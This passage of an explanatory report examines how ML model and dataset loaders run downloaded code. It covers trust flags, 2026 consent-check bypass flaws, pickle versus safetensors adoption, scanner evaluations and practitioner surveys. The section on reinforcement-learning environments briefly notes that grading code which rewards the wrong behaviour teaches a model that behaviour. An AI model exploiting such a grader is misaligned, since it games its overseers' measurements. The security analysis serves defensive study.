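Builder code still runs. Users in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* point out that a researcher can call a builder directly and turn its output into a dataset. This also lets researchers use data whose owner forbids rehosting, since a Parquet copy on the hub would break the licence. Loading a dataset with a script always involved running a program, but researchers now have to get the code and run it themselves. In its current manual, Hugging Face defines a dataset as a directory of data files in generic formats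 and a README file.

### Why models kept their scripts

A dataset script prepares data before anyone uses it, so someone can run it once, save the result and discard the script. This doesn't work for model code, which has to run every time the model does.

Siddiq and colleagues explain that early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a settings file could describe them completely. A settings file isn't enough for FNet, a newer design that Hugging Face added to transformers in version 4.11. FNet is based on BERT but replaces self-attention, the step that relates the words of a text to each other, with a Fourier transform, a standard mathematical operation from signal processing. A settings file for BERT can change the number or width of its layers, but it can't replace attention with a Fourier transform unless someone has already written the code for it.

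Once that code is part of the transformers library, FNet's weights need no script. The same release added code for GPT-J, a language model whose inventors had published it in their own repository a few months before. Four contributors then wrote it into the library. Nobody adds the code for many other models, so they keep their scripts permanently. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in around 45,000 repositories, which is too much for the library to include.

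Instead of shipping code with a model, developers could store its calculations in a fixed format, as TensorFlow does with its graphs of operations. This would limit the model to operations the format supports, so anyone who invented a new one would still have to supply code for it. A fixed format therefore suits finished products better than research. People who download a model also often want to examine and change it, which is easier with readable Python than with an exported graph.

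### Code without consent in 2026

In 2026, security researchers reported several flaws in the trust flag for models. The worst let code run on computers without their owners' consent.

One flaw was in the transformers library. Underhill (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that researchers at the security company Pluto found that a model's settings file could make the library download and run code from the hub without a prompt or warning, even with `trust_remote_code` off. The flaw affected only people who had also installed an optional package for speeding up models on graphics processors. Hugging Face has since fixed it, but vulnerable versions had been downloaded about 232 million times by then. This figure is a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the same version repeatedly and many installations lacked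 the optional package.

The others were in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three flaws that the security firm Zafran found there. The library checked for consent at one point and loaded the code at another, so the loader could run code that the check had missed. On May 1, 2026, Hugging Face released a fix that moved the check to the step that loads the code. Both articles describe researchers' demonstrations, and neither mentions an attack on real users through these flaws.

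A milder problem remained open longer. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of software flaws, described it on September 1, 2026 in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent check*. One function in transformers saved a Python file from the model's repository to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. The file did not run without consent, but it stayed on the disk if the user refused, and CERT/CC warned that loading a trusted model later might use the file. Hugging Face had not published a patch when the report appeared.

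These bugs all arise because the loader can fetch and run code. The flag works only if developers check it on every path to running code, immediately before the code runs. A new feature can add another path, and its developers may be thinking about speed rather than consent. In version 4.0 of the datasets library, `load_dataset` has no step for running a script, so there is no consent check to forget. Reading data can still go wrong in other ways. According to Mascellino, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face went through dataset processing.

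Even a flag that works perfectly is crude, because it can only allow or block everything in the repository. Siddiq and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker takes over a respected author's account. Users who turn on the flag because they trust the author then run the attacker's code. Pinning the revision protects them only if the one they picked was sound. The flag is useful as a notice that a download contains a program, but users need something else, such as a sandbox, to limit the damage the program can do.

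### Reinforcement-learning environments

While Hugging Face was removing scripts from datasets, other developers were starting to share reinforcement learning environments, which need scripts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. An environment contains the tasks, any tools or simulated world the model uses, and the code that calculates the score. That code may be one line that compares two answers to a math problem, or it may run a whole set of tests for a programming task.

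Prime Intellect, an AI company that develops open training tools, opened its Environments Hub in August 2025. People publish environments there as ordinary Python packages. Each package has a `load_environment` function that returns the tasks and the code for grading them, and a training program can load an environment by name. In October 2025, Meta and Hugging Face introduced OpenEnv, in which an environment normally runs as a small server inside a container, a partly isolated space on the computer. The training program sends the server an action and receives the result and a score.

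Both projects bundle code with data by design, and for most environments it would be hard to do otherwise. A simulated web shop has to respond to whatever the model clicks on, and no table of fixed rows can cover every case. In this respect an environment is more like a new model architecture than like SQuAD. But a list of math problems with known answers is just a table, and a library the user has already installed could check the model's answers against it. Publishing such a list as a package is a convenience, as many of the old loading scripts were.

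People who install a Python package know that they are installing software, whereas users of `load_dataset("squad")` may not have realized that they were running code. But an environment's code runs for as long as training lasts, while a loading script finished within the first few minutes. A package from the Environments Hub runs with the user's own permissions unless the user isolates it. OpenEnv's containers improve on this, but they share the host's operating system kernel, so they separate programs less strictly than virtual machines do. Users also usually install a small client package from the environment's author to communicate with the server, and this package runs outside the container.

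Isolating the grading code in a container can't protect the score, because the code's purpose is to send that score back to the training program. If the code gives high marks for the wrong behavior, whether because of a bug or malice, the model learns that behavior.

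## Counts from public repositories: how common the practice is

Release notes and manuals describe how a loader handles code in a download, but not how many downloads contain any. Several research groups have counted, mostly on Hugging Face. Their results can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they counted different kinds of code in different sets of repositories. One group found custom scripts in fewer than 2% of models, while another found pickle files in almost half of the popular ones.

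### Scripts on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues made the broadest count of scripts. Of 15 hubs, they kept the five that were public, allowed them to list every repository, and worked with standard loaders that can run custom code. They counted a repository if it had a `custom_code` tag or contained a Python file with a name that loaders look for, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`.

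| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMLab (mostly image models) | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| ModelScope (run by Alibaba) | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab both score 100% because of how the researchers counted. Every model on PyTorch Hub needs a `hubconf.py`, and the researchers included all of OpenMMLab because it has its own loading library. The two hubs have only 42 repositories between them, so they hardly affect the total of 46,097.

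Some of the repositories in that total are probably duplicates. OpenCSG gained 4,876 custom-code repositories, about four fifths of all it had, in June and August 2024. The researchers attribute the August spike to a new feature for copying repositories in bulk from other sites.

Counting by file name also includes code that never runs. The researchers traced which files a loader could reach and found 67,009 of 128,487, or just over half. But the 1.74% estimate covers only scripts, not pickles, so a repository with pickled weights and no script counts as having no custom code.

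On Hugging Face, people created a few dozen custom-code repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in the peak month, April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the peak to that month's releases of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which many people adapted and uploaded again. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the dates match. Growth was uneven, with only 1,258 new repositories in August 2025, a month the researchers also describe as a surge.

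Hugging Face (2026) reports that the numbers of model and dataset repositories on its hub also nearly doubled. More scripts therefore don't necessarily mean that a larger share of models had them, and the study doesn't report monthly shares.

A share of repositories is also a poor measure of use. A tally counts DeepSeek-R1, which came with a script, the same as a model nobody has opened since its author uploaded it. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) listed 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. After they excluded those less than about six months old and those smaller than 300 MiB, 967,002 remained. Only 66,909 of these, about 7%, had two or more likes.

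### What the code checkers flagged

Siddiq and colleagues also checked the scripts for security problems. They used three programs that search source code for risky patterns without running it, and a fourth that looks for signatures associated with malware. On Hugging Face, each of the four flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. These figures are less worrying than they sound, given what the alerts were about.

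Bandit, the first checker, flagged 2,824 repositories. About 78% of its alerts, 74,298 in all, were for `assert` statements. An `assert` stops a program when something that should be true is not, such as when a table has the wrong number of columns. Bandit warns about them because Python can run with these checks turned off, so a programmer shouldn't rely on them for security. In a script that builds a neural network, they are usually just good practice. Bandit's most frequent high-severity alert appeared only 56 times.

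More than 98% of the alerts from the second checker, CodeQL, came from one rule, which flags code where the time taken to compare a secret could help someone guess it. Code that defines a model rarely handles secrets, so these alerts probably arose because "token" means a piece of text in language models but a kind of password in security. The same confusion may account for many of Bandit's 10,097 alerts about passwords written into the code. The researchers did not test this explanation.

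The third checker, Semgrep, flagged 1,691 repositories. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified involved deserializing untrusted data, mostly through pickle. Some scripts open pickles themselves, so a user who picks a model because its weights are in safetensors could still load a pickle through a script in the same repository.

The researchers used YARA, the signature tool, to check the repositories against 7,657 rules and found matches in 2,562 repositories. About 83% of the matches were for a file format used for 3D visualization. The next most common, at about 4% each, were for traces of two virtual machine programs. The researchers' results section says these matches are not clear evidence of malware, which is a better guide than the reference to "malicious code" in their conclusion. The team also ran four scanners designed for model files and found nothing in the code that a loader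 would run.

A single alert, even for an `assert`, is enough for a repository to count as flagged. The researchers cite earlier work that put Bandit's precision at about 91%, but that presumably measures how often the reported pattern is present, not how often it is dangerous. A flagged repository may not be malicious, and Bandit could miss harmful code that none of its rules cover.

### Converting older models to safetensors

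Hugging Face has a tool that converts PyTorch's pickled weights to safetensors. Anyone can run it on any public repository, including someone else's. The tool then opens a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can merge, close or ignore.

Casey and colleagues studied these requests and the histories of 1,032 repositories created before safetensors came out in September 2022 and last modified in 2024. The histories included 4,889 changes to model files, of which 418 (9%) added safetensors files.

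That 9% share of changes understates how many repositories converted, because an owner may update the old weights many times but needs to convert them only once. The researchers also report that 394 repositories, or 98.7% of those that converted, kept their old PyTorch files. This implies that about 399 repositories had converted, or nearly four in ten.

Four in ten is probably too high for old models in general, because merging a conversion request counts as a modification. A neglected repository could have entered the sample only because its owner merged a request in 2024. The tool made 131 conversions on March 27, 2024, about a third of those in the sample. The researchers suspect that a new version of the tool prompted these conversions but found no firm evidence.

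About 96% of the changes that added safetensors were merges of requests the tool opened automatically. Most of the others came after November 2023, more than a year after the format's release.

Across the whole hub, the researchers found 43,596 conversion requests to 35,094 repositories. Owners had merged 13.9% of them, or about 6,000, and left 83.5% open. The merged share rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Owners merged 93% of the requests from Hugging Face's own staff.

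Casey and colleagues take the open requests as a sign that developers distrust the tool or don't want it. Some developers complained of faulty conversions, but only 27 requests had two or more comments from people. I suspect many owners never looked at the requests. A stranger may have made the request, and the owner may have moved on to other work years before. The merge rate therefore reflects how many owners were still paying attention as well as how many wanted safetensors.

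Even a successful conversion usually left the pickle beside the new file. Older programs could still load the model, but anyone who opened the pickle took the same risk as before.

### Pickle among popular models

Kellas and colleagues looked only at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They took ten snapshots between January 2023 and March 2025, during which the number of such repositories rose from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last snapshot, 44.9% contained a pickle file, and about 21% offered their models only as pickles. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

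Downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising. Those with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors files had 1.7 billion. The larger figure is hard to interpret because repository totals don't show which file people opened, and some loaders choose safetensors when both are available.

*DITTO*, from October 2026, uses nearly the same download threshold but covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 10,023 such repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickles, about a fifth of the share that Kellas and colleagues found among popular repositories of all ages. Because the earlier sample included older repositories that people still download, comparing the two doesn't measure change over time. But the difference suggests that people publishing popular new models mostly avoid pickle, while older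 models keep it in use.

There are big exceptions among the new models, such as a pickle-based model from OpenAI that had 7.2 million downloads a month. The 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle-based files, about ten each, so counting files gives a very different impression from counting repositories.

#### How many the restricted loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues also checked how many popular models PyTorch's restricted loader blocks. Of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, they were able to examine 1,426. They listed the functions referenced in each file, without loading it, and compared them with PyTorch's approved list.

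The restricted loader would reject at least one model in 219 repositories, or 15.4%. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study. The files referenced only 36 different unapproved functions and classes, many from familiar libraries such as NumPy and transformers.

The other 85% of models needed nothing beyond PyTorch's short list. Their files held mostly tables of numbers and a few simple objects. Pickle's flexibility made these models more convenient to save, but the finished files didn't require it.

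For the rest, a library's maintainers may make the choice. Flair, a library for analyzing text, turns the restriction off in its loader because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's approved list. Its users get the old behavior even with the newest PyTorch.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this choice between refusing a harmless model and dropping the restriction. It makes a separate approved list for each library:

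1. PickleBall reads the library's source code, starting from the type of model that the user expects to load.
2. It works out which other types of object such a model can contain, and which functions rebuild them.
3. It repeats this for each new type until there are none left, and saves the names as the approved list.
4. When the user loads a file, PickleBall replaces anything not on the list with an empty stand-in, and stops with an error if the model tries to use it.

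The stand-ins help because models often contain unneeded leftovers from training. The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Both PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader blocked every malicious model. PyTorch's loader also refused 95 of the harmless models (37.7%), while PickleBall refused 51. The researchers had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them.

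The 37.7% is a poor estimate for the whole hub because all 95 refusals came from four libraries, and more than half came from one, a version of the image-recognition system YOLO. The 15.4% from the larger sample is a better estimate of how often the restricted loader blocks loading, at least for popular pickle-only repositories.

### Why adoption looks both low and high

Siddiq and colleagues describe the adoption of safer formats as low and say that only 6.6% of models use safetensors. They say their own results show this, but they counted scripts, not weight formats. The 6.6% comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face descend from one another. By contrast, a supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's April 2026 announcement calls safetensors a "de facto standard" for distributing open-weight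 models.

The studies differ in what they counted and when:

| Study | What it counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Changes to model files in 1,032 older repositories | Up to August 2024 | 9% added safetensors |
| Casey and colleagues | Automatic conversion requests | November 2022 to 2024 | 13.9% merged |
| Kellas and colleagues | Repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads | March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle |
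| Laufer and colleagues | Models released with weights | 2025 | 6.6% used safetensors |
| *DITTO* | New repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |

Most of these results are consistent with each other. Owners of old models were slow to accept conversions, while developers of new models increasingly started with another format. The shares of pickle and safetensors also don't have to add up to 100%, because a repository can hold both formats or neither. GGUF, for example, is a popular format for running language models and doesn't use pickle.

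The 6.6% is harder to reconcile with the other counts. Wu and colleagues found safetensors more often in the most downloaded tenth of their sample than in the bottom 80%, but the association was weak, at 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, so differences in popularity may not explain the figure. Their sample leaves out repositories with fewer than two likes, though, and the gap could be larger with those included.

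I put little weight on the 6.6% figure. Laufer and colleagues mention it in one sentence of an appendix and don't explain how they calculated it. Their dataset contains descriptions of models rather than the model files, so the figure may depend on how the models were labeled. It is weak support for the claim that developers are still rejecting safer formats.

None of these studies measured how often a loader ran code from a downloaded file. That would require knowing which file each user opened, which library version they used, and whether the trust flag was on.

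### What the hubs check

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the safeguards on the five hubs as of October 2025, using documentation and any code that was public:

- Hugging Face scans every upload for malware, suspicious functions in pickles, and passwords published by accident. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, supply further scans. The hub also gives badges to verified organizations, but these confirm who the organization is, not that its code is safe.
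- OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before accepting it, which is manageable with 16 repositories.
- PyTorch Hub leaves the decision to the user, through prompts and the `trust_repo` flag.
- ModelScope shows a warning about remote code, but only after the download.
- OpenCSG relies on its community and published guidelines.

The researchers found no documented automatic scanning on the last four hubs, though these hubs may run scans they don't document. None of the five offered comprehensive sandboxing for custom code while a model loads. Even on Hugging Face, the sample code on a model's page could include the trust flag without a warning beside it.

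Siddiq and colleagues cite a 2025 Protect AI report based on scans of 4.47 million model versions, and a figure of 226 million scan requests a month as of April that year. These figures show how much scanning was done, not how many dangerous files were found. There were about 50 requests a month for each model version, so most were probably repeat checks of the same files. The researchers also cite a separate project, MalHug, that identified 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts. That is a small number for a hub with millions of repositories, but it includes only what the project detected.

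*DITTO* gives a more detailed view of the labels that Hugging Face's pickle scan produces. Among the files from popular new repositories, 8,859 had a result:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 65.9% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 33.8% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |

The scan compares the names of the functions in a pickle with lists of safe and dangerous ones, but does not establish what the functions would do in that file. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were adapted YOLO models that used a general Python function to look up part of an object by its name, a normal step in rebuilding the model. The researchers don't report inspecting every file in the other two groups by hand, so we can't determine from the labels how many files were malicious.

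The researchers tested three existing scanners and their own, also called DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones that they had assembled. DITTO records what a pickle would do and asks a language model to judge whether that looks like ordinary model loading. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
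|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Fickling flags almost everything because its default list allows only a few basic functions, and real models need more. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed no malicious files in this test but flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Its false alarm rate on ordinary uploads may be lower, since the researchers deliberately included the 21 false alarms from the hub and hundreds of files for which the hub had no result.

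DITTO's score comes from a test that its developers designed, and the score depends on which language model makes the judgment. The scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with a smaller model from OpenAI and made no mistakes with one from Google.

Even the labels in such tests can be wrong. Many of the files came from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had used for PickleBall, and *DITTO* concludes that one of the 84 models labelled malicious in that collection was harmless. Small error rates also matter when malicious files are rare. If DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% held for the 9,544 pickle-based files in the new repositories, it would wrongly flag about 67 of them, and someone would have to check each flagged file before calling it malicious.

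## Practitioners' own accounts: why the practice seemed reasonable

Some people who used pickle every day knew it was unsafe. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer, tries to explain why they used it anyway in *What's with ML software and pickles?*, an undated essay on the blog Made of Bugs. Elhage had published one of the first public accounts of an attack on a program that relied on pickle, and for years regarded the format's popularity in machine learning with "horror" and some disdain. Elhage still dislikes pickle but, after working in the field, no longer blames its popularity on ignorance or laziness.

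### Saving a model that keeps changing

Elhage starts from the point that researchers are trying to produce knowledge rather than software. They write code to answer a question, and they expect most of their ideas to fail. They usually discard the code from a failed experiment, and they often rewrite the code from a successful one for the next project because they understand the problem better by then. Usually, the only people who ever open a file are the ones who wrote it.

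Under these conditions, pickle's faults matter less. If every file comes from within the team, an attacker has little opportunity, though some risk remains. A file that stops loading after an upgrade is a problem only if someone still needs it. Designing a proper file format is mostly wasted effort for experiments that nobody will look at again.

Elhage imagines a researcher who is testing a new model design. She has to send the design to a cluster of computers for training, save checkpoints in case the hardware fails, and load the finished model again for further tests. If she described the design in JSON, she would have to write code to turn the description back into a model, and extend both whenever she invented a new component. With pickle, she can save the whole model object in one command, whether she has adjusted a small part deep inside it or replaced the entire architecture.

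If she reorganizes her code or adds a setting, her old files may no longer load. But she will never reopen most of them, and for the few that matter she can go back to the version of the code that produced them.

If the project goes well, the breakages start to cost her time, so she separates the model's settings from its code. She puts the settings into a small object, which she still pickles, and writes a function that builds the model from them. The settings might look like this:

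```
ModelConfig(layers=12, width=768, activation=new_function)
```

The two numbers would fit in any data-only format. The third setting is an activation function, a simple calculation that a network applies to a layer's output, and researchers like to try new ones. She could keep a table that matches names to functions and save only the name. But Python already has such a table for everything in its modules, and pickle uses it, so she puts the function directly into the settings. Later she lets a setting hold a function that builds a whole part of the model.

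Her settings can now call nearly any code, and old files break much as they did before. She made this trade deliberately. The settled parts of the design are plain values, and only the parts she is still experimenting with refer to code. Hydra's `_target_` line meets the same need by letting a text file name the code to call.

Elhage considers all of this "basically fine", if distasteful and risky, as long as the files stay inside a trusted team. Problems arise when researchers use pickle out of habit in other situations, and when toolmakers build that habit into software for everyone. Elhage's main example is PyTorch, which pickles by default although most files need only lists and dictionaries of text and tensors. Most of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined needed nothing beyond PyTorch's approved list, which supports this point.

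Elhage also argues that few people turned on `weights_only` while it was optional because, for a user who isn't under attack, all it can do is stop a file from loading. Users notice at once when a file fails to load, but they have no way of noticing the option's benefit.

The researcher in this story is invented, though Elhage draws on experience of doing such research and supporting other researchers. The essay describes `weights_only` as available but off by default, which dates it to between October 2022 and January 2025. By then, PyTorch had used pickle for more than five years. Elhage can therefore explain why pickle was a sensible choice, but can't establish whether anyone chose it for those reasons. Researchers who had copied the habit from older Python libraries would have produced the same files.

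### What developers wrote when something went wrong

Siddiq and colleagues studied what developers wrote about trust flags. They searched for the terms `trust_remote_code` and `trust_repo` on Hugging Face's forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The search returned more than 13,000 GitHub issues alone, so they kept issues and pull requests only if the title contained one of the terms. Two researchers then picked out the relevant posts. They agreed only moderately on which posts to include, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and a senior colleague settled the differences.

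Of the 612 posts they kept, 519 were GitHub issues or pull requests. People write these to report a fault or propose a change, so it isn't surprising that many were about compatibility. Some developers used a high-level function that didn't pass the flag to the underlying loader. Others couldn't deploy a model because their hosting service didn't allow remote code, or because the model's script needed a different version of the library.

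In other posts, users misunderstood the flag. Siddiq and colleagues report that many thought it only allowed loading metadata, or descriptive information about the model. Some confused the flag with pinning a revision and believed that doing one made the other unnecessary. A user with either belief could turn on the flag without deciding to trust a stranger's program.

Other developers understood the flag and refused to use it. Some cited company security policy or feared malicious code, and some were entering models in public rankings whose organizers prohibited the flag. They copied repositories and edited the files by hand, or altered the library itself, to avoid turning it on. Others asked the library's maintainers to add the model's code to the official release, which would have made the flag unnecessary.

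The search could find only people who knew the flag's name. Until December 2023, Hugging Face's datasets library ran loading scripts without any flag, so the users who were least aware of the practice had no flag name to mention. People also rarely post on a forum when a model loads without trouble. These posts are good evidence that the confusion existed, but they can't show how common it was among all users.

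Casey and colleagues did a similar analysis of 418 discussions about safetensors. They ranked Stack Overflow posts and GitHub pull requests by how closely the text matched the phrase "model serialization safetensors", kept the top results, and removed irrelevant ones. They added discussions from the page for Hugging Face's conversion tool. The two people who sorted the discussions into themes agreed closely, with a score of 0.88, but both had only one or two years of software engineering experience.

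Most of the themes were practical. Developers wanted to know how to load the new files, convert old ones or fix an error, and some complained that a model behaved differently after conversion. In one pull request, developers turned safe serialization off because their model didn't support it. But some people compared safetensors with pickle and pointed out the danger, and one expected the industry to change formats because of it.

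In the few conversion requests that drew substantive discussion, the main worry was whether the converted file worked. One developer wrote that the point of safetensors was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and praised its loading speed. Casey and colleagues conclude from such exchanges that outside developers seem less concerned about security than Hugging Face's staff. One comment is weak evidence for that, and elsewhere they describe developers as strongly interested in safe formats, though the two descriptions could fit different people. Everyone in this sample had at least heard of an alternative to pickle.

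### Interviews and surveys

Interviews can reach people who would never have posted about a trust flag. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) contacted the 50 most prolific holders of paid accounts and the 50 most prolific holders of free ones. They interviewed 12 people, which is a response rate of 12%, not the 24% they report. The interviewees had published between 4 and 2,500 models on the hub and probably knew it much better than a typical user.

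All 12 practitioners preferred to get their models from a hub, even when they had found the architecture in a research paper. They valued ease of use and did not think it was worth spending much time understanding scripts from GitHub. One called Hugging Face's models "plug and play". If a model on the hub had its own script, the loader ran it without users having to read it.

When the interviewers asked what made reusing models difficult, ten people mentioned missing information and nine mentioned models that performed worse than their authors claimed, but only three raised security or privacy. Jiang and colleagues' examples of these concerns include sending confidential data to Hugging Face's servers and using a model trained with bad intentions, but not code that runs when a file opens. Most participants also considered popularity when choosing a model, as a sign that the community trusted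 it. A high download count is fair evidence that a model works, but much weaker evidence that anyone has read its code.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and engineers directly about security in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited participants through Upwork, a website for freelancers, with an advertisement that did not mention security, so it did not particularly attract people interested in the subject. The interviews covered attacks that fool a model or corrupt its training data, so they bear on file loading only by analogy. Nearly half the participants had never heard of such attacks, and only one had put a defense in place.

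Several participants did not see security as part of their work. One said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." Their employers' training covered passwords and suspicious emails but not attacks on models, and only three participants had taken a university course that covered such attacks. Several assumed their data was safe because it was internal, though they did not know whether anyone had checked it. Someone who assumed this would also see a colleague's pickle file as harmless.

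When asked who was responsible for protecting a model, participants named the security team, the web developers or the owner of the company. One said that projects were "squeezed into very short time intervals" and left no time or energy for defenses. But when Mink and colleagues explained the attacks, several people wanted to learn more, so some of the indifference came from never having heard of the problem. The participant who took the attacks most seriously worked for a defense contractor and saw them "all the time".

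Employers had similar priorities. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) covers 28 organizations. All of them called the security of AI systems important to their business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many of the security analysts also expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against manipulation already. But TensorFlow's and PyTorch's developers tell users in their security policies to treat a model as a program and protect themselves. Each side could therefore assume the other was handling the risk.

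Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners and found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived threats. This fits the interviews, but the survey doesn't show whether people who know about a danger change what they do.

#### The same danger under two names

Only one of the surveys, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), asked directly about loading models. It recruited people through social media and professional contacts without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 participants, 53 had loaded or shared models, and only their answers were analyzed. Thirty-three of those 53 specialized in machine learning or AI, and nine in cybersecurity.

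Each person rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running each of four short scripts for loading a shared model. They then picked reasons for any discomfort from a list or wrote their own.

| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
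| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

A malicious file can run arbitrary code when either setting is `False`. Yet 44 people saw the danger in the Keras script and only 28 saw it in the PyTorch one. The settings' names probably explain much of the difference, a possibility Digregorio and colleagues raise. `safe_mode=False` is practically a warning, whereas `weights_only=False` sounds like a choice about how much of the file to load.

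Even the figure of 28 may overstate how alert people are at work. The respondents had a list of possible risks in front of them and were comparing scripts that differed in one word. Before January 2025, a typical PyTorch program didn't contain this setting, so nothing in the code prompted the programmer to consider the risk.

Respondents who felt safer with safe mode on were partly right, because it blocks some dangerous files. But Digregorio and colleagues found previously unknown flaws that let code run even with it on. Google's security team told them, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Of the 44 respondents from outside cybersecurity, 40 were not worried about arbitrary code once safe mode was on. The sample was a small group of volunteers, but the change in the Keras ratings is too large to be due to chance.

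### Testing the explanations against the record

Practitioners' reasons can sound convincing and still be wrong, but the dates of warnings and the counts of files provide a check on them.

Toolmakers kept the defaults even though they knew that pickles could run code, so ignorance can't explain the choice. Python's developers gave up on checking pickles in 2003 and relied on a warning instead. The developers of scikit-learn and PyTorch put warnings in their manuals but still recommended or used the format.

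Ignorance explains more about users than about toolmakers. Some users thought the trust flag concerned metadata, and nearly half of Digregorio and colleagues' respondents did not list arbitrary code execution among their worries about unrestricted pickle. Users who were unaware of the danger had no reason to demand a safer default, so toolmakers would have felt little pressure from them.

Elhage's explanation, that researchers had other priorities, works well for files that never leave the team. It doesn't fully explain why many researchers didn't switch to a plainer format when they published a model, even though by then the design had stopped changing and strangers would open the file. Nearly half of the popular repositories still contained pickles in March 2025. The simplest reason they didn't switch is that `torch.save` writes a pickle for experiments and finished models alike.

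Technical need explains even less of the use of pickle. Google's libraries largely avoid it, which Elhage treats as proof that a field can work without it. But Elhage also thinks PyTorch probably became dominant because researchers found it easier to learn and modify, and so hesitates to call Google's libraries the ideal. Most dataset scripts weren't strictly necessary either, since Hugging Face could replace their output with tables. New architectures do need their own code, but fewer than 2% of Hugging Face's repositories contained any.

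#### Old files and old programs

Backward compatibility is the explanation we can test most clearly, because Hugging Face introduced the same practice twice. It required consent for model code from the start, but didn't require it until 2024 for dataset scripts, which existing programs already relied on. The comparison is imperfect because the company may have had other reasons to be warier of model code, but it is hard to see how ignorance or technical need could have produced the difference.

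Keras's developers kept support for an older file format after introducing safe mode, but the loader silently ignored the setting for those files. They extended the protection to them in version 3.11.3, after Digregorio and colleagues reported the gap. The same researchers found that after the release of version 3.9.0, which included important security fixes, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones. They don't consider this rigorous proof, and automated systems may account for many of the downloads. Still, such figures give developers a reason to keep supporting old files.

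The need to keep old files loading explains why people kept the default after they knew it was risky, but not why they chose it in the first place, when there were no old files.

#### The reward for one line of code

Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, offers an explanation for the early choices, although the essay is about the speed of research, not security. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, argues that machine learning advanced quickly because its researchers reached "frictionless reproducibility". They share their data, share code that others can rerun in full, and compete on public tasks with an agreed score and a ranking. Most importantly, each of these is available immediately, without asking permission, from "a single line of code", so a scientist can start running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it.

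Donoho thinks even a little friction is enough to put people off. His example is Seurat, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells. A biologist he worked with first asked what it was and whether to trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist said nobody would take Donoho seriously if he did not use it. Donoho looked at competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was the easiest to learn and apply to new data. The biologist's question was about trusting scientific results, not about malicious code, but Donoho gives no indication that anyone answered it before Seurat became widely used.

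This is one anecdote, and Seurat may have had other merits. Donoho's larger claim is also open to dispute. The journal that published the essay printed 16 discussions of it, listed in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024). Lorena Barba titled hers "The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction", and Juliana Freire asks in hers whether the approach can scale beyond machine learning.

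Loading scripts and PyTorch Hub fit Donoho's description closely, because they gave the user a working dataset or model with one line of code. Any safeguard that made the user stop and read a script would have removed some of that convenience.

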